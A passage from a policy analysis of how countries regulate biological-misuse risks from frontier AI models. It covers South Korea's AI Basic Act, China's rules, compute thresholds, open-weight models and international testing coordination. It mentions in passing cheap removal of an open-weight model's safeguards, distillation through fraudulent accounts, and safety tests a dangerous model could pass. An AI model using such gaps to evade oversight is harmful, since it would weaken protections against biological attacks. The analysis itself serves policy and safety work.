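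Certification might also reduce developers' legal exposure, though it wouldn't remove it. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI laws should not in itself protect them. Under that approach, a favorable independent assessment would help a developer show that it had been careful, but an unfavorable one would help plaintiffs if the developer had released the model anyway. Testing therefore lowers legal risk for companies that act on the results, but could raise it for companies that don't. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient by itself, partly because the damage from a biological catastrophe could far exceed what any developer is able to pay.

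The most certain benefit of a binding condition is that careful companies no longer have to compete with rivals that save money by skipping safeguards. In the invented example, a penalty of more than 5 for dropping the filters would make it worthwhile for both companies to keep them, and both would be better off than if neither had any. A company that already pays for strong filters therefore has a selfish reason to support the rule, and in this case its interest matches the public's. The rule protects such a company only from competitors it can bind, which may not include foreign developers whose open-weight models anyone can download.

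## Weak or differing standards across countries

A penalty for skipping biological safeguards deters only the developers who are subject to it. Outside the EU and the United States, the rules range from a binding safety law in South Korea to voluntary testing in the UK. China requires companies to pass an assessment before they launch some services, but mostly because of harms other than biological misuse. None of these countries has published what result on a biological test would keep a model off its market.

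### What binds in South Korea, China, the UK and Japan

South Korea has had a binding AI law, the AI Basic Act, and a decree on how to apply it since January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korean officials called the law's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. This claim is hard to reconcile with the EU's duties, which had begun more than five months earlier, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

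The duties are in Article 32 of the Act. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) comes from a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. As BSA summarises it, the article applies only to AI that meets all of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

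The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These conditions and duties don't mention biology. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would surely count as a risk to life, but the company has to decide that itself and choose its own tests.

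South Korea's AI Safety Institute could help with that choice. A presentation by Korea AISI (2025) lists CBRN information among the misuse risks of general-purpose AI. By law, the institute researches evaluation methods and supports companies with Article 32, but its tasks don't include approving models.

According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Act and the decree are binding on companies, and the ministry's notices will be too, but its guidelines are not. The ministry released its safety guidelines on the day the Act took effect. The notice that spells out the duties was still a draft on August 24, when BSA asked the ministry to pause it until a review of the whole Act was finished.

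According to BKL, another law firm, companies that disobey a corrective order face fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government planned a grace period before imposing any. The cheaper of the two biology benchmarks that METR priced cost $0.4 million, so a company could save money by skipping the tests and paying the fine. Min, a privacy lawyer who reviewed the draft decree in 2025, thought it made the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic". That seems a fair description of the fines, though a large company might still obey an order to protect its reputation.

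China comes closer to requiring permission. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose publicly available service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. But assessors mostly look for illegal or discriminatory content, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights, which account for most of the 31 risks listed in a 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee.

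China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons, but it is only guidance. The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not clearly cover a company that posts a model's parameters for people abroad to download, which is the kind of release that matters most to other countries.

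The UK has one of the best-known government evaluators, the AI Security Institute, but the government has been reluctant to legislate early because it worries that a law could slow the industry and soon go out of date. The institute therefore depends on developers' cooperation and can't block the release of a model it finds alarming. Japan AISI, which has about 23 staff, published a voluntary guide to safety evaluation, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2025).

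### One model under different cut-offs

The EU would presume that a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, because its threshold is 10²⁵, but the same model would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold at which the main American and Korean rules begin to apply.

| Rule | Compute cut-off | What it means for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
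| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No duty to publish a risk assessment at launch |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| South Korea's Article 32 | 10²⁶ | Not covered |
| China's Interim Measures | None | An assessment if the service could influence public opinion |
| UK | None | Testing if the developer agrees |

This gap matters because some dangerous models may take less than 10²⁶ operations to train. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to an OpenAI proposal for common limits on AI development with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the figure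 was often far lower, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The most worrying models could still be above the line. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models had used more than 10²⁶ operations and that several of its Opus models had used less. If he is right, the American and Korean cut-offs still cover the models with the strongest biological abilities, at least for now.

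Models as capable as Fable 5 may not stay above the cut-off of 10²⁶ operations for long. Nesov also guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods can match it with about a third as much computing. That would put an equally capable model right at the cut-off, and one more improvement would put it below. These are one person's estimates, but the trend towards needing less computing is hard to dispute, because Kaplan himself attributes the low figures to rapid progress in training methods.

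Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, so the gap changes little for Anthropic. It matters more for a developer that would publish only what the law requires.

#### How each law counts

Two laws with the same computing cut-off can cover different models because they count different kinds of computing. The AI Act's recitals include computing used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model). SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but doesn't mention synthetic data. South Korea's draft notice counts all computing related to training, including data preparation, but lets a company leave out whatever didn't materially improve performance. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a material contribution.

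In an invented example, a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data. California would probably leave out the synthetic data and count 9 × 10²⁵, just below its cut-off. South Korea could include it and count 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above its own, unless the developer argued that the synthetic data had hardly helped. The EU would cover the model on any of these counts.

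According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic's low figures include reinforcement learning, so leaving out the later stages of training doesn't explain them. It is less clear whether the figures include synthetic data, which could move a model near the threshold across it.

The Korean draft also has a problem with models that customers train further. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a customer adds 2 × 10²⁵ more. The customer would take on every duty under Article 32, including the duty to assess risks from training it never saw, while the original developer would have none. BSA reasonably objects, and proposes that the customer be responsible only for its own changes. But then nobody would have to assess the biological knowledge that the model already had. This case will be rare because few customers could afford that much extra training,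 but it shows that total training compute doesn't indicate which company is able to test for which risks.

Lowering every cut-off to 10²⁵ would close the present gap, but it would also cover many more harmless models, and the cut-off would need to be lowered again as training became more efficient. A better approach for biology might be a low cut-off that triggers only a cheap set of automated questions, with the more expensive duties depending on the result. Many of these questions are now too easy for the leading models, but a poor score can still be useful evidence about a smaller model. Anthropic's proposal for slowing AI development also relies on several measures, including evaluations of finished models, rather than on a single figure for training compute.

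### How differing standards fail

A country can require a biological test that no model ever fails. For example, a safety exam might have 2,000 questions, 50 of them about biological misuse, and a pass mark of 90%. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 50 and safe answers to the rest would pass with 97.5%. That government pass may mislead buyers and foreign officials more than having no test would.

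If every model passes a test, outsiders can't tell whether the models are safe or the test is too easy. One check is to test a model that evaluators know is dangerous, such as a version of a leading model without safeguards. If that model also passes, the test isn't measuring the danger. A government could run this check and publish the result without revealing the questions.

Developers can also choose where to launch, but they have more to lose by avoiding a large market. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, so a developer could avoid it only by giving up its customers there. A smaller country has less leverage. If South Korea alone set a demanding biological test, some developers might launch there last or not at all.

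People can use a model in countries where it isn't offered, as the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September showed. A model launched only in a lenient country would therefore soon have users in strict ones.

Too many tests can also be a problem. If several governments each want weeks of access to a new model, they may repeat much of each other's work and still get different results, only because their methods differ. The developer could then cite the most reassuring result, and a government that wanted to block the model could cite the least reassuring one.

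Better reporting can show that two institutes tested different versions of a model, but as NTI points out, it can't establish that their methods measure the same thing. A novice trial in one country and a virology exam in another may both be sound and still support different conclusions about whether to release a model.

### Open-weight models across borders

Differences between countries do the most damage when a model's parameters are free to download. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees began the investigation in April and looked at where the models come from, how developers train them and how companies acquire them.

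The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee took documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that these firms had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. In their full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the committees conclude that such use is widespread and hard to track, because a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". A regulator trying to recall a model would therefore have trouble finding the copies.

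The report's most striking evidence about dangerous abilities concerns hacking. In September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided five months earlier was too dangerous for general release. According to the report, removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

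SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead, close to the five months in the hacking example, though biology may not follow the same timetable. If the gap is similar for dangerous biological abilities, withholding an American model would delay their spread by months, not years. That delay could still help if governments used the time to strengthen defences such as the screening of DNA orders. Once the abilities had spread, every developer could argue that its own release added little risk.

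According to the report, major Chinese developers also used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy the models' abilities. If so, a biological filter that blocks dangerous answers would also keep those answers out of the copies' training data, though the copies might pick up the same knowledge elsewhere.

The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison works for a company that depends on a foreign supplier. It is much weaker for biological misuse, since a person planning an attack wouldn't stop using a model because a company such as Airbnb had replaced it. The report also calls for the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative. That might reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall an American model with dangerous biological abilities either.

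Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and an evaluator with a downloaded copy can test its biological capabilities without the developer's permission. The UK or South Korea could run such tests within days of any release and tell their own health and security agencies what to expect.

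By then it is too late to prevent the release. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can insist on a test beforehand. For a Chinese open-weight model, that government is China's, so a biological release condition in China would protect people in other countries more than most rules those countries could pass themselves. The same is true of American rules for American open-weight models, but the voluntary federal review reportedly excludes them.

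### What coordination can offer

#### Agreeing on methods

The working group NTI convenes with Concordia AI is one of the few places where Chinese evaluators discuss biological testing with Western ones. NTI doesn't publish the participants' names, and nobody may attribute remarks to them, so that they can openly discuss flaws in their methods.

The group plans to identify what two evaluations must have in common for their results to be comparable, and to write a shared reporting template, as the STREAM standard did for benchmarks. Participants will also each decide what the same finding means for safeguards, deployment and release. If they disagree, the group will try to determine whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or applied different decision rules. Knowing the reason would help governments tell whether they need more testing or a political decision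 about acceptable risk.

The group won't test or certify models, audit companies or make release decisions. Participants may discuss only public information, so they can't exchange private test questions or unpublished results. These rules probably make Chinese and American participation possible, but they also prevent the most convincing check, in which evaluators from both countries run the same private test on the same model.

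#### Testing together and accepting each other's results

Government institutes can go further with partners they trust. The network they formed after the 2024 Seoul summit includes the UK, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. Its July 2025 exercise focused on AI agents, particularly leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. A biological exercise would be harder because some of the relevant knowledge is classified. However, the British and American institutes have already tested one model's biological abilities together.

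Pooling the work would make most sense for expensive studies. Australia has given its institute A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. At recent exchange rates, a laboratory trial like Active Site's would cost more than a third of the institute's annual funding. Several institutes could share the cost of one larger trial, which would also be better at detecting a moderate uplift.

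Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another government's test instead of repeating it. Drug regulators in the EU and the United States already do this for many factory inspections. Developers clearly have an interest in mutual recognition. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules and procedures. The request was reasonable, but it also gave companies a convenient reason not to hand over their models for testing.

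Developers could take their models to the most lenient institute in the scheme and then use its approval everywhere. Governments could reduce this risk by recognising each other's measurements and leaving decisions about deployment to each country. A British institute might report what a model can do with and without its safeguards, and the EU and South Korea would each judge whether that was acceptable under their own law. The scheme would still need a minimum standard for the tests, and members would have to be willing to reject a partner's poor work.

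#### Political agreements

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, addresses part of this problem. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts could be useful in biology, where a user banned by one company may move to another. But the Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

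Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN has the advantage of including both China and the United States, but its record on biology is less encouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 and still has no inspectorate to verify that countries comply.

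A framework for AI would face its own verification problem. Several proposed agreements would detect violations by monitoring the large computing clusters that companies use for training. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such plans, because a project that needs less computing is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows. The worry may be greater for biology than for AI in general, since a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

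None of these proposals would give an international body the power to stop a release. The most useful result they could achieve soon is probably modest, such as each government promising to have its own developers' open-weight models tested for biological risk before release and to warn other governments about bad results. Even that would require the participation of China and the United States, the two countries missing from the Paris Call.

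### The case for several standards

Countries may be more likely to catch a dangerous model if they don't all use the same test. Suppose three institutes each have a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous ability. If their tests are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 97.3%. If all three use the same flawed test, the chance may stay at 70%, because they will tend to miss the same things.

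Independent tests also increase the chance that at least one institute raises a false alarm about a safe model, from 5% to 14.3%. This would be a serious drawback if any single alarm blocked the model worldwide, but it is acceptable if an alarm leads the other institutes to examine the model more closely.

Different countries' tests are not fully independent, because the same few specialists write many of them. Countries that want the benefits of varied tests would have to pay for new ones, ideally written by people who don't already work for other countries.

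The compute cut-offs show the value of having more than one rule. If the EU had copied the American figure, Anthropic's disclosure would have meant that models near the frontier were outside every major law based on computing power. The EU's lower figure covers those models, so other governments can see whether the extra coverage reveals any dangers or mainly produces paperwork. A single world standard written in 2024 would have prevented that comparison, and dozens of governments would now have to agree on how to change it.

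The comparison works only if countries describe their results in the same terms. This is a reason to agree on a common reporting format and common rules about which version of a model to test, while leaving the tests and thresholds to each country. Countries already borrow from each other to some extent. South Korea's institute has published a Korean guide to the EU's Code of Practice (최, 송 and colleagues, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*). The Asia Business Daily reports that the Korean ministry considered both the EU's and California's computing-power cut-offs before choosing 10²⁶. The ministry has indicated that it may adjust the figure, and BSA expects the current review of the Act to ask whether computing power is still the right criterion.
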